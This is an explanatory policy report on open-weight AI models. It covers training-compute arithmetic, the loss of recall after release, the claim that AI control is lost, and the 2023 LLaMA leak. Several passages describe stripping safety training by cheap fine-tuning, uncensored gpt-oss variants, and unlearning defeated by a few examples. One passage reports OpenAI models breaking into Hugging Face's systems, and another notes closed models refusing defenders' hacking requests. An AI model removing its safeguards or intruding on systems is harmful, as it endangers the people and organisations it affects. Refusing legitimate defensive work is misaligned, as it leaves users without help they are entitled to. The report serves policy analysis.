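# Open-weight AI models and the claim that control of AI is already lost

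## What model weights are and what a release gives away

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude models, stays on computers run by its developer or a hosting company, and people can use it only by sending requests to a service. The difference matters for governing AI because an operator can switch off a service, but a developer cannot switch off copies of a model that others have downloaded.

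Nobody can recall the copies of a model once its weights are public. Because capable models have already been released, some people argue that control of AI is lost. How far that conclusion holds depends on what the released file contains and what its publisher keeps.

### A file of numbers

A language model is a neural network, a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another through successive layers. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights hold what the model has learned. Engineers also call them parameters and give a model's size as its parameter count. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network uses a long series of multiplications and additions to predict the next token. The software running the model then adds that token to the text and runs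 the network again, building the answer one token at a time.

Developers set a model's weights by training it rather than by writing them by hand. Their software feeds the network an enormous amount of text, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The main stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A later stage, post-training, takes less computing power and more human labour. It turns a network that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them.

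Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. The weights stay fixed during inference, and every copy of them works as well as the original.

Training a model takes far more computing than running it. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, a model with 116.8 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the file takes up 60.8 GiB, small enough to fit on a memory stick, and the model runs on a single graphics processing unit (GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI work) with 80 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's H100. Training it took 2.1 million hours of work by H100 chips, or about 240 years for one chip working alone.

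### Counting the arithmetic

The usual unit for this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. For most language models a rule of thumb gives the training total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

People often write training compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains the 6 on its methods page, *Estimation*. To process one token, the network uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6. If the developer trains on the same text more than once, its tokens count toward D each time.

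In an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) applies the rule to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and gets about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The rule ignores the extra computation that very long inputs require, but it's close enough for most purposes.

Sparrow, a small invented model, has 2 billion parameters, and its developer trains it on 100 billion tokens. Training takes 6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹¹) = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. An H100 chip has a theoretical peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent of the peak, according to Epoch AI. At 40 per cent, one H100 would train Sparrow in about five weeks.

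Running Sparrow (inference) needs only the forward pass, so each token takes 2 × 2 billion = 4 billion FLOP. An answer of 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) takes 4 × 10¹² FLOP, or one 300-millionth of the training compute. With two bytes for each weight, the file is 4 GB. Anyone who downloads it gets the result of five weeks of training for free and needs little compute for each answer. But a company that serves 300 million answers of this length uses as much compute on inference as the developer used on training, which is one reason why a lone user with the file can't match a firm that owns a data centre.

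The rule needs adjusting for many recent models, including gpt-oss, because they use a design called mixture-of-experts. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that parts of the network consist of a pool of separate sub-networks, called experts, and that a small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. In gpt-oss-120b, the router picks 4 of 128 experts, so only 5.1 billion of the 116.8 billion parameters are used for a given token. Epoch AI counts only these active parameters when it estimates compute.

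The machine still has to hold every expert in memory, because the next token may go to different ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which needs about as much compute as a 13-billion-parameter model but as much memory as a 47-billion-parameter one. If Sparrow's developer rebuilt it with 10 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, the training compute would stay the same and the file would be five times as large. A headline parameter count can therefore be misleading about how much compute a model took to train.

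### What a host can do and a publisher can't

A developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, cap the rate of requests, detect anomalous activity, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer can no longer do any of this with that copy.

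Toh and Jain oppose the release of frontier-class weights, but Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who see large benefits in open release, describe the loss in much the same terms in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. OpenAI did too when it released its own model. It wrote in the gpt-oss card that determined attackers could train away the model's refusals after release, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

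| Lever | Closed model | Downloaded copy of an open-weight model | What others can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use | The host can see the requests and look into abuse | The developer sees nothing by default | A company that hosts the model for customers can watch for misuse |
| Limiting access | The host can turn customers away, cap their requests or close their accounts | The developer has only the terms of the licence | Hosting companies can turn customers away |
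| Updating safeguards | One change reaches every user | The developer can publish a corrected version, and users can ignore it | Hosting companies can install the new version or add filters |
| Withdrawing the model | The host switches it off | The copy goes on working | Download sites can remove the file, which stops new downloads there |

The last column depends on where people run the model. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish a user's own machine, a rented general-purpose cloud, and a dedicated host that offers named models as a service. Only the dedicated host routinely knows which model is running, so it is the most promising partner for a developer who wants to regain some monitoring. The largest models are awkward to run at home, so many ordinary users presumably go to such hosts for convenience, but someone with bad intentions and the right hardware doesn't need to. Similarly, Bengio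 and colleagues regard removing a file from a download site as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy that someone else has stored or re-uploaded.

Licences do little to control how released weights are used. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence forbade military use. Anyone with the weights can also weaken a model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

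Closed models are vulnerable too. In another experiment that Toh and Jain cite, researchers removed a closed model's protections through the developer's fine-tuning service. The provider of a closed model can at least notice such an attack and shut the account, but that helps only if the provider monitors for attacks and acts.

In this report, *control of copies* means the power to recall, disable or alter weights that are already public. Once a model has been widely downloaded, nobody has that power, and no later law or company decision can restore it. A developer can also lose control of copies through a leak, as Meta did with its LLaMA model in 2023. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) says that developers cannot shut down the systems others build on their weights, whether the weights were leaked or released.

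Many users choose open-weight models because they can run them without the developer's involvement. A hospital can use one on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. A researcher can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas a closed provider may have retired its model by then.

### What stays behind

Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. In software, the term implies that outsiders get what they need to study, change and rebuild the program. Kapoor and colleagues define an open model by its weights alone and don't require developers to provide data, code or computing power, which matches what most developers do. Meta, for example, publishes the code that runs its Llama models but not the code that trained them.

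OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is typical. The company's help page directs users to the weights, reference code for inference and guides for running the models. In the model card, OpenAI discloses little about the training data except that it was trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and that the company filtered out harmful material, especially on biosecurity. OpenAI says it used post-training techniques similar to those behind o3, an earlier closed model. This is not enough information for an engineer to rebuild gpt-oss.

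Some developers release more than the weights. BigScience, a research collaboration, also released the data and code for its model BLOOM. But even the most complete release doesn't include the computing cluster or the staff who know which design choices worked and which wasted time. Developers of closed models also have their users' requests and feedback, which Kapoor and colleagues note that open developers generally lack.

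The FLOP count of a published model measures the run that produced it and leaves out much of the trial and error behind that run. The European Commission, for example, lets developers exclude from their training compute totals failed experiments in generating training data, and exploratory research that improves the model only through what the staff learn from it.

Someone who has downloaded Sparrow and wants a better model can fine-tune it for legal drafting, shrink it to fit a phone, merge it with another model or connect it to a web browser. All of these start from abilities that Sparrow's developer has already paid for. Training a successor with ten times the parameters on ten times the text would take a hundred times the compute by the 6ND rule, or 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is five weeks on a hundred chips or nearly ten years on one. She would also have to find a trillion tokens of good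 text and write training software that keeps a hundred chips busy. Starting from Sparrow's weights might help, but she can't get the text or the chips from the file. The strongest models cost far more to develop. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

This is why having access to a model is different from being able to build the next one, and why the position of the frontier matters. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date. It moves whenever somebody trains a better model, while a published model stays about as capable as it was at release, except for what users gain through fine-tuning and better tools.

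Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, the teacher. This is a cheaper way to follow the leading AI companies than repeating their work. It requires only the teacher's outputs, not its weights, so it also works to some extent on closed models. Bengio and colleagues think it can speed the spread of advanced capabilities for that reason, but they add that it can't directly advance the state of the art, because someone must first train the teacher.

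## The claim that control is already lost, premise by premise

Downloading a model doesn't give anyone the means to build a better one, but people who say that control of AI is lost don't have to claim that it does. In its strongest form their argument joins the impossibility of recall to two claims about supply:

1. Nobody can recall weights that are already public.
2. Models close to the frontier are public, or soon will be.
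3. Making such models is cheap enough that no one can stop every supplier.
4. So nobody can control AI any longer.

The argument has force because the public models are good, and when one supplier stops publishing, another takes its place. If only old and weak models were public, it would matter little that nobody can recall them. And a government could deal with the suppliers directly and let the old copies go out of date if only two or three companies could ever make strong models.

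### Who argues this, and to what end

Most people who reason this way are opposing a particular rule. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, gave the fullest version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), his July 2023 reply to a proposal for government standards on how companies develop frontier models. He called the attempt to control the use of AI "pointless and ineffective". He reasoned that weights are only numbers, so anyone who gets hold of the file can pass it on for free, and that plenty of people know how to get files by bribery or blackmail. A company or government unwilling to do that, he added, could train its own model for about $100 million. He also argued that a cap on training compute would fail because volunteers could train a model together by linking their gaming computers over the internet, as they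 had done for the research project Folding@Home, and a government could prevent this only by policing every personal computer.

Howard still thought governments could act. He wanted them to regulate what people do with AI, for instance by requiring disclosure when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, and he thought hardening tools such as benchtop DNA printers would be a smaller job than restricting the world's computers. He expected licensing to limit the general public to restricted services, while rich companies and thieves had the full models.

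The same reasoning came back in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model strong enough to revive talk of restrictions in Washington. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a new group of nearly 200 American startups and small technology companies, wrote to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The companies argued that restricting access to open-weight models "wouldn't stop their proliferation" but would weaken the startups that use them, as quoted in The Week's *AI: China's 'open-weight' models might be the future*. According to Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA': startups pressionam Trump contra restrições sobre modelos da China* (2026), they reasoned that published weights cross borders at almost no cost, so the government should keep to measures it can observe and enforce. They were open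 to stricter requirements for some foreign-controlled models in government systems and critical infrastructure, and even to limits on American releases if the government could show that publication itself created a material risk and that narrower safeguards wouldn't be enough.

The startups also expected a ban to be ruinous. One member, Suhail Doshi of the AI company Particle, predicted that it would make hundreds of companies shut down immediately, according to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*. That could happen only if the ban changed which models American companies run, and it probably would. According to Science and Technology Daily's *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026), Chinese open-source models made up more than 30 per cent of American companies' weekly usage on OpenRouter, a platform that gives companies access to many different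 models, from February to July 2026. A government can regulate an intermediary like OpenRouter. The US government can't delete every copy of Kimi K3 around the world, but it can make it very hard for a law-abiding company in California to build a product on the model.

Larger companies followed two days later with their own open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia and Microsoft both posted. Willison (2026) recounts in *Open letters about AI development* that the first signatories included Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that by 2 August there were 235, including Amazon and OpenAI. The signatories conceded that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they didn't infer that AI is uncontrollable. They argued against "premature restrictions" because open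 models help defenders against cyberattacks and keep the market competitive, and because closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They also asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, which suggests that startups need more than downloaded weights.

In *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), the policy writer Kristian Stout uses the argument more narrowly still. He opposes bans and export controls on weights because the files cost almost nothing to copy and already exist around the world. He grants that export controls on physical equipment can gain time, and he thinks companies that sell access to closed models are well placed to catch abuse, since they can see accounts, payments and patterns of queries. The Open Source Initiative argues in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that restrictions would make the models opaque to American researchers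 while leaving them available to everyone else.

Other people welcome the loss of control. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, argued in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" that AI had already escaped containment. He reasoned that AI consists of mathematics and code that anyone can learn from free courses, and that stopping its spread would take a tyranny that watched every computer. In a podcast about the essay, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), he argued that the free market should decide the future of AI. The essay was also aimed at Washington, where he said a "hysterical freakout" had arrived, as Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*.

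Andreessen returned to the subject in *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event* (2024), a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen published on Marginal Revolution. He said that keeping code secret is poor security because code is easy to steal. A thief can, for example, get a cleaner to put a USB stick into a machine at night. He preferred to publish code and build it so that it stays secure when attackers can read it. That is good advice for a web server, because its owner can patch the flaws that attackers might exploit. A model that helps someone write malware is a different problem, because it is doing what its user wants and the developer can't patch the user's copy.

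In August 2026 the Chinese state newspaper China Daily used the image of the genie to welcome open-source AI. *Open-source genie to be let out of bottle* dismisses the safety case for closed models as a way to protect high prices, and applauds the idea that a handful of companies should not control AI. People usually say that the genie is out of the bottle when they mean that it's too late to act, but the editorial describes a release that hasn't happened yet and that someone still has to decide to make. It says the genie is "about to be let out" by Meta and other US developers, with help from Washington, so Chinese companies should prepare for tougher competition.

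Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts the same facts about recall and regrets them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports his view that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update them after release. But in a July 2026 statement from Anthropic, he denied seeking a ban on open-weight models and asked instead for measures to keep powerful chips away from authoritarian governments, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He would have no reason to ask for these if he thought all control was lost.

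### How "control" changes its meaning

Howard and Andreessen come closest to the full conclusion that nobody can control AI. To reach it, they have to use "control" more broadly than the fact about recall supports. That fact concerns *control of copies*, the power over weights that are already public. The conclusion also covers *control of releases*, the power to decide whether later, stronger models become public; *control of the frontier*, the power to decide who can build more capable models and how fast; and *control of harm*, the power to limit the damage people do with public models.

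The argument also moves from control of particular files to control of AI in general, including models that nobody has trained yet. And it moves from one party's loss of control to everyone's. The signatories of the larger letter wrote only that the *original developer* loses control of the weights. A novelist can't recall the copies of a book she has sold, but she can still decide not to publish the sequel, and a court can still punish a reader who uses the book to commit fraud.

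Each wider conclusion therefore needs a further premise.

| Conclusion | Premise that it needs besides the fact about recall |
|---|---|
| Control of copies is lost | None, once people have downloaded the model widely |
| Control of releases is lost | At each level of capability, some developer will publish a model, or someone will steal one and publish it |
| Control of the frontier is lost | Building stronger models takes nothing scarce enough for anyone to withhold |
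| Control of harm is lost | Once a person has the model, nothing else stands between him and the damage |

Control of releases is easy to lose because one publisher is enough to make a level of capability public. Suppose *n* developers can reach a certain level, and each has an independent probability *p* of publishing within a year. The probability that the level stays private for the year is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 20 per cent, three developers have about an even chance of all holding back (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), while ten have about one chance in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Real developers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but the formula shows that the premise about cheapness matters a great deal, because cheapness raises *n*.

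The formula also shows what a rule can achieve without stopping every supplier. If a rule brought *p* down to 5 per cent for all ten developers, the chance of getting through a year without a release would rise from 11 to 60 per cent. The chance of getting through five years would still be only about 8 per cent. On these made-up numbers, the rule would delay a release by a year or two but would not keep the models secret permanently.

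Theft, which Howard and Andreessen both stress, can defeat a developer's attempt to keep a model closed, but the thief doesn't have to publish the weights. A spy agency that stole them from a rival would have good reason to keep them to itself, in which case the developer would no longer have sole control of the model but the public still wouldn't have a copy. Weak security at the laboratories is therefore stronger evidence that closed models will reach other powerful organisations than that everyone will have them.

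For control of harm, the missing premise is nearly true of some kinds of misuse and plainly false of others. A swindler who wants to send a thousand persuasive emails needs little besides the model and a list of addresses. Someone who wants to make a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and suppliers or police may notice him. Public weights can also help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team reportedly turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after guardrails kept closed American models from helping. That account comes from China Daily, which has an obvious interest in telling it, but the difficulty is real, because a provider that refuses all requests about hacking also refuses some from people under attack.

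### A model that anyone can run and few can improve

The argument goes furthest beyond its evidence on control of the frontier, as a numerical example shows. Heron is an invented open-weight model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token. Its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND rule took 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At half a byte per weight, the file is 500 GB, which fits in the memory of one server with eight H100 chips. A small company, a university department or a criminal gang could rent such a server.

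From the day of release, anyone with this server can run Heron and change it. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens could be enough to remove the model's refusals or to teach it a company's paperwork. It takes at most 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the server can do in less than three hours if its chips reach 40 per cent of their peak. The user would need to keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added ones, because training all the weights would not fit in the server's memory.

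If Heron's successor takes ten times as much training compute, or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the server's owner would need about 900 years to train it. A developer with 10,000 H100 chips would need nearly nine months. If 100,000 of Howard's gamers each contributed 10 trillion operations a second around the clock, they would need almost three years, even with no time lost exchanging updates over home internet connections. And no ordinary gaming card could hold the whole model.

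Once Heron is released, no one can control the copies, and the harm done with them is harder to control. But the release barely changes which organisations can build its successor, and whichever of them builds it will decide whether to publish it.

In a footnote to *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander explains why people once expected something worse. He recalls that he and others objected to OpenAI's original 2016 plan to be open. They didn't yet know about compute, training or scaling, and they assumed that AI would take the form of algorithms "that could simply leak". In that case, anyone with an open model could have been their own frontier lab. Instead, Alexander writes, people can use such a model "but not improve upon it".

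The argument that control is already lost would be a good one in the world Alexander feared, where the secret of AI is an algorithm that runs well on any computer. Publishing that algorithm would end control of copies and control of the frontier at the same moment. With large neural networks, a leaked file ends control of copies of that model but not control of the frontier, which also depends on data centres that can't be leaked.

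His remark that users can't improve a public model is a little too strong. They can fine-tune it and give it better tools, and a rival laboratory could use Heron to write code or produce training data. Better methods also reduce the compute the successor needs. If they reduced it tenfold, the lone server would still need 90 years, but 1,000 chips could do in nine months what previously took 10,000 chips the same time, and many more companies can get 1,000 chips. More developers could reach the frontier this way, even if no one could build a frontier model at home.

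### When control lasts only a few months

A defender of the argument can accept all of this and still say that control is lost, because people who call for control of AI usually want more than a delay. Astral Codex Ten puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of the best open-weight model. Suppose a company keeps a model closed because it is good at hacking, monitors its customers and bans those who misuse it. If an open-weight model with the same ability appears six months later, these precautions have kept that ability from the public for half a year. The company will have a newer model to guard by then, but anyone can download one that matches the old model's hacking ability.

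The strength of this reply depends on whether a danger comes from what a model can do at all or from how it compares with the models on the other side. Amodei's worry about biology is of the first kind. In the Anthropic statement, he fears that sufficiently capable models could soon help people turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defences would take years to put in place. If he is right, protection against that danger ends when a public model becomes good enough, even if closed models are better still. For an ability like this, control that lapses after six months can fairly be called lost, unless someone uses that time to build other defences.

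Success in hacking depends more on how the attackers' models compare with the defenders'. A software company whose model is six months ahead of the attackers' can find and fix flaws in its software before their models find them, if it acts in time. It keeps this advantage as long as the frontier keeps advancing and open-weight models keep trailing it. Nvidia and its co-signers also compare the two sides when they argue that defenders need models with capabilities comparable to the attackers'.

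The reply also makes the lapse sound automatic, as if it happened at a fixed rate. Capabilities become public because companies such as Moonshot and Meta pay to train models and then choose to publish them. If these companies stopped, the best public models would barely improve while frontier models kept advancing. Several companies and at least two governments each control some releases, but none can control the others' releases. An agreement between the United States and China, however hard to reach, could still hold back the successors of Kimi K3, even if this divided control may look to an official in Washington much like no control. The agreement could not undo the release of Kimi K3 itself.

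## What the LLaMA leak of 2023 made irreversible

Three years before Moonshot chose to publish Kimi K3, Meta lost control of a model that it had meant to share only with researchers. It announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Anyone could read the paper, but people who wanted the weights had to apply. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would grant access case by case to academics, government and civil-society organisations and industrial laboratories, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Meta wanted outsiders to have the weights because few of them could afford to train such models, and it hoped they would help with known problems such as bias and misinformation.

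The restriction lasted a week, until somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on Friday 3 March. The link led to a torrent, which lets users copy a file from one another's computers, so nobody could stop the copying by shutting down a central server. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone asked Meta to add the link to its LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

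Meta didn't deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy. Meta also asked hosting sites to remove copies, starting with Hugging Face on 6 March. A Hugging Face employee, osanseviero, announced one such request on the affected page in *Legal issue(s)* and invited both sides to comment publicly. On 20 March Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a page whose script fetched the weights from another site. Meta (2023) alleged that most of the copies other users had made of this page also infringed Meta's rights, and GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 pages.

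These sites complied, but the torrent had no central host to take it down, and Meta couldn't delete the copies on people's own drives. By then the models were also easier to run, because on 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released llama.cpp, free software for running LLaMA on ordinary computers.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", because most of the public still lacked proper access while any malicious person could get it. He was partly right, because the licence would deter a company with lawyers but not a spammer. But many people who used the torrent were hobbyists and programmers who wanted to try the model.

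### What the senators asked

On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior Republican of the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. They told him that Meta should have known the weights would spread, and complained that the model would help with almost anything (Senator Hawley's office, 2023). ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, but LLaMA wrote it.

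That comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to be an assistant, while LLaMA had only been pre-trained and had no refusals for anyone to remove. But the difference would matter little to a parent who received the note. The senators had less evidence of actual harm. Their worst examples involved ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion. For LLaMA, three months after the leak, they could cite automated conversations on a dating app and wrong answers from Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot built on the model.

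The senators sent Zuckerberg nine questions and asked for answers by 15 June. They wanted to know what risk assessment Meta had made, how it had vetted the researchers, what it had done to track the copies, and whether it had a policy on when a model is too capable to publish. Two questions concerned Meta's use of customers' data, and none asked it to get the weights back. The senators accepted that a model like LLaMA, once public, would always be available to criminals, so most of what they asked could only affect the next release.

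One question about the leak was how many researchers Meta had approved. If Meta sent the model weights to 1,000 people and each independently had a one in 1,000 chance of passing them on, the probability that nobody did would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With 100 recipients, it would be about 90 per cent. Vetting lowers the risk from each person, but the total risk still grows with each new recipient.

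The senators also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own computers. A careless researcher could then have leaked some of LLaMA's answers but not its weights. The distinction still matters because *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists controlled downloads for approved users, the method Meta used for LLaMA, as one alternative to full release. The framework was written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

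### The memo about moats

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal memo titled "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI." A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense, is a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. Sernau argued that Google was losing its edge to open models such as LLaMA rather than to OpenAI (Fortune, 2023). He thought open models were faster, easier to customise, more private and, for their size, more capable.

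Someone posted the memo on a public chat server, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, after verifying that it was genuine. They stressed that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called it the most interesting writing he had seen about language models in a while. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in July that he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions.

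As evidence, Sernau cited what outsiders had done with the leaked weights within weeks. *Google's Internal Memo*, an unsigned summary by Continuous Delivery 2.0, lists some of this work: compressed versions of LLaMA that ran on ordinary processors, cheap fine-tuning on consumer hardware, and Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model that supposedly reached more than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality.

Sernau was right that outsiders would adapt a good model quickly and cheaply. His larger claim, that open models would overtake Google and OpenAI, has not come true so far. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still placed the leading closed models ahead, though by less than a year. The closed developers have kept their lead, but they have to win it again with every model. That isn't much of a moat, so he was partly right here too.

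He also gave the volunteers too much credit. Alpaca and Vicuna were both built on LLaMA, which Meta had paid to train, and their makers would need someone else to supply the next base model too.

### How much computing escaped

Meta trained LLaMA-65B on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives a training compute of 6 × (6.5 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A thousand H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak could do that much computation in 16 days. On 14 March, eleven days after the torrent appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4. It didn't disclose the training compute, but Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 37 times as much as LLaMA-65B. The same thousand chips would need about nineteen months.

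Meta's paper *LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models* reports that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of its size, and that the largest version competed with Chinchilla and PaLM, two of the strongest models then known. According to CyberScoop, LLaMA was the most powerful language model available to the public.

Meta's decision to train a small model on a large amount of data made the leak more useful to the people who downloaded it. A well-known guideline for using training compute efficiently recommended 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters. Meta trained its smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens and found that it was still improving. The extra training was expensive, but Meta had already paid for it, and everyone who got the file had a model that was cheap to run.

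The leaked file didn't contain the means to build something like GPT-4. A rival would have learned more from Meta's description of the model's architecture and sources of text, but Meta had published that in a paper a week earlier, so the leak added only the weights. In April 2023, a company called Together AI began rebuilding the training data from the paper's description, and its first version had about 1.2 trillion tokens.

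### Leaks and decisions to publish

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta published Llama 2, whose largest version had 70 billion parameters. This time anyone could get the weights, and the licence allowed many commercial uses. Companies unwilling to use the leaked weights could now build products on a better model. Meta kept publishing larger models, and within seventeen months of the leak it had released one trained with more compute than Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.

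| Model | Date | How the weights became public | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | March 2023 | Leak | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | They didn't | about 2 × 10²⁵ (Epoch AI's estimate) | 37 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | Meta published them | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | Meta published them | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Meta published them | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 67 |

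(The figures for Meta's models follow from the 6ND rule.)

The leak may have pushed Meta toward openness. The company had seen how much free work outsiders would do on its models, and its attempt to restrict access had failed. But Meta was leaning that way before the leak. In the February announcement, it presented LLaMA as part of its commitment to open science, and the senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success.

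Meta lost control of the copies of LLaMA in the 2023 leak, but it could still decide not to release later models. It announced Llama 4 Behemoth, with about 2 trillion parameters, in April 2025 and never released the weights.

Other companies' best-known open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, also became public because their developers published them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They evidently don't count LLaMA, whose weights Meta itself had sent out. The lack of known thefts may be due more to thieves keeping quiet than to good security at the laboratories. Bengio and colleagues think that security may be too weak against the most sophisticated attackers, and some of the repairs, such as securing the supply of hardware, would take years.

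A leak from a leading laboratory could also be worse than a planned release. A company that intends to publish a model can test what people might do with it, remove dangerous material from the training data, and hold the model back if the results are bad. It might skip some of these precautions for a model it expects to keep on its own computers, and a leak would then release the model without them.

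### What nobody can undo

Nobody can recall weights once they have been widely copied, and anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with its refusals removed appeared after its release. Errors in a published model can last as long as any copy does, and if many products are built on that model, they inherit its weaknesses and each product's developer has to choose to fix them.

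Hosts can make copies harder to find, as Hugging Face and GitHub did, but LLaMA lost most of its importance because newer models surpassed it. When Meta published Llama 3 in April 2024, Zuckerberg said that the version with 8 billion parameters was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2. Today anyone can legally download a better model than LLaMA-65B with an eighth of the parameters.

LLaMA can still write a begging letter as well as it could in 2023. It has lost value only in comparison with better models, many of which are also public. Their release doesn't protect anyone from misuses that LLaMA already handled well enough. The strongest model that anyone can download may improve quickly or slowly, but it won't get worse.

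Developers can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so they have good reason to try reversible steps first. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, the company let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings in 2026, then widened access, including through its own service, and published the weights only after safety evaluations. This order is sensible because the company could have stopped at any step before the last.

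### Safeguards that outlast a release

Researchers have tried to build protections that survive tampering after release, but most hold up poorly. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. Unlearning is meant to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge, but it tends to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. In one study they cite, further training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading unlearning methods. They add that evaluations often overstate how durable these defences are.

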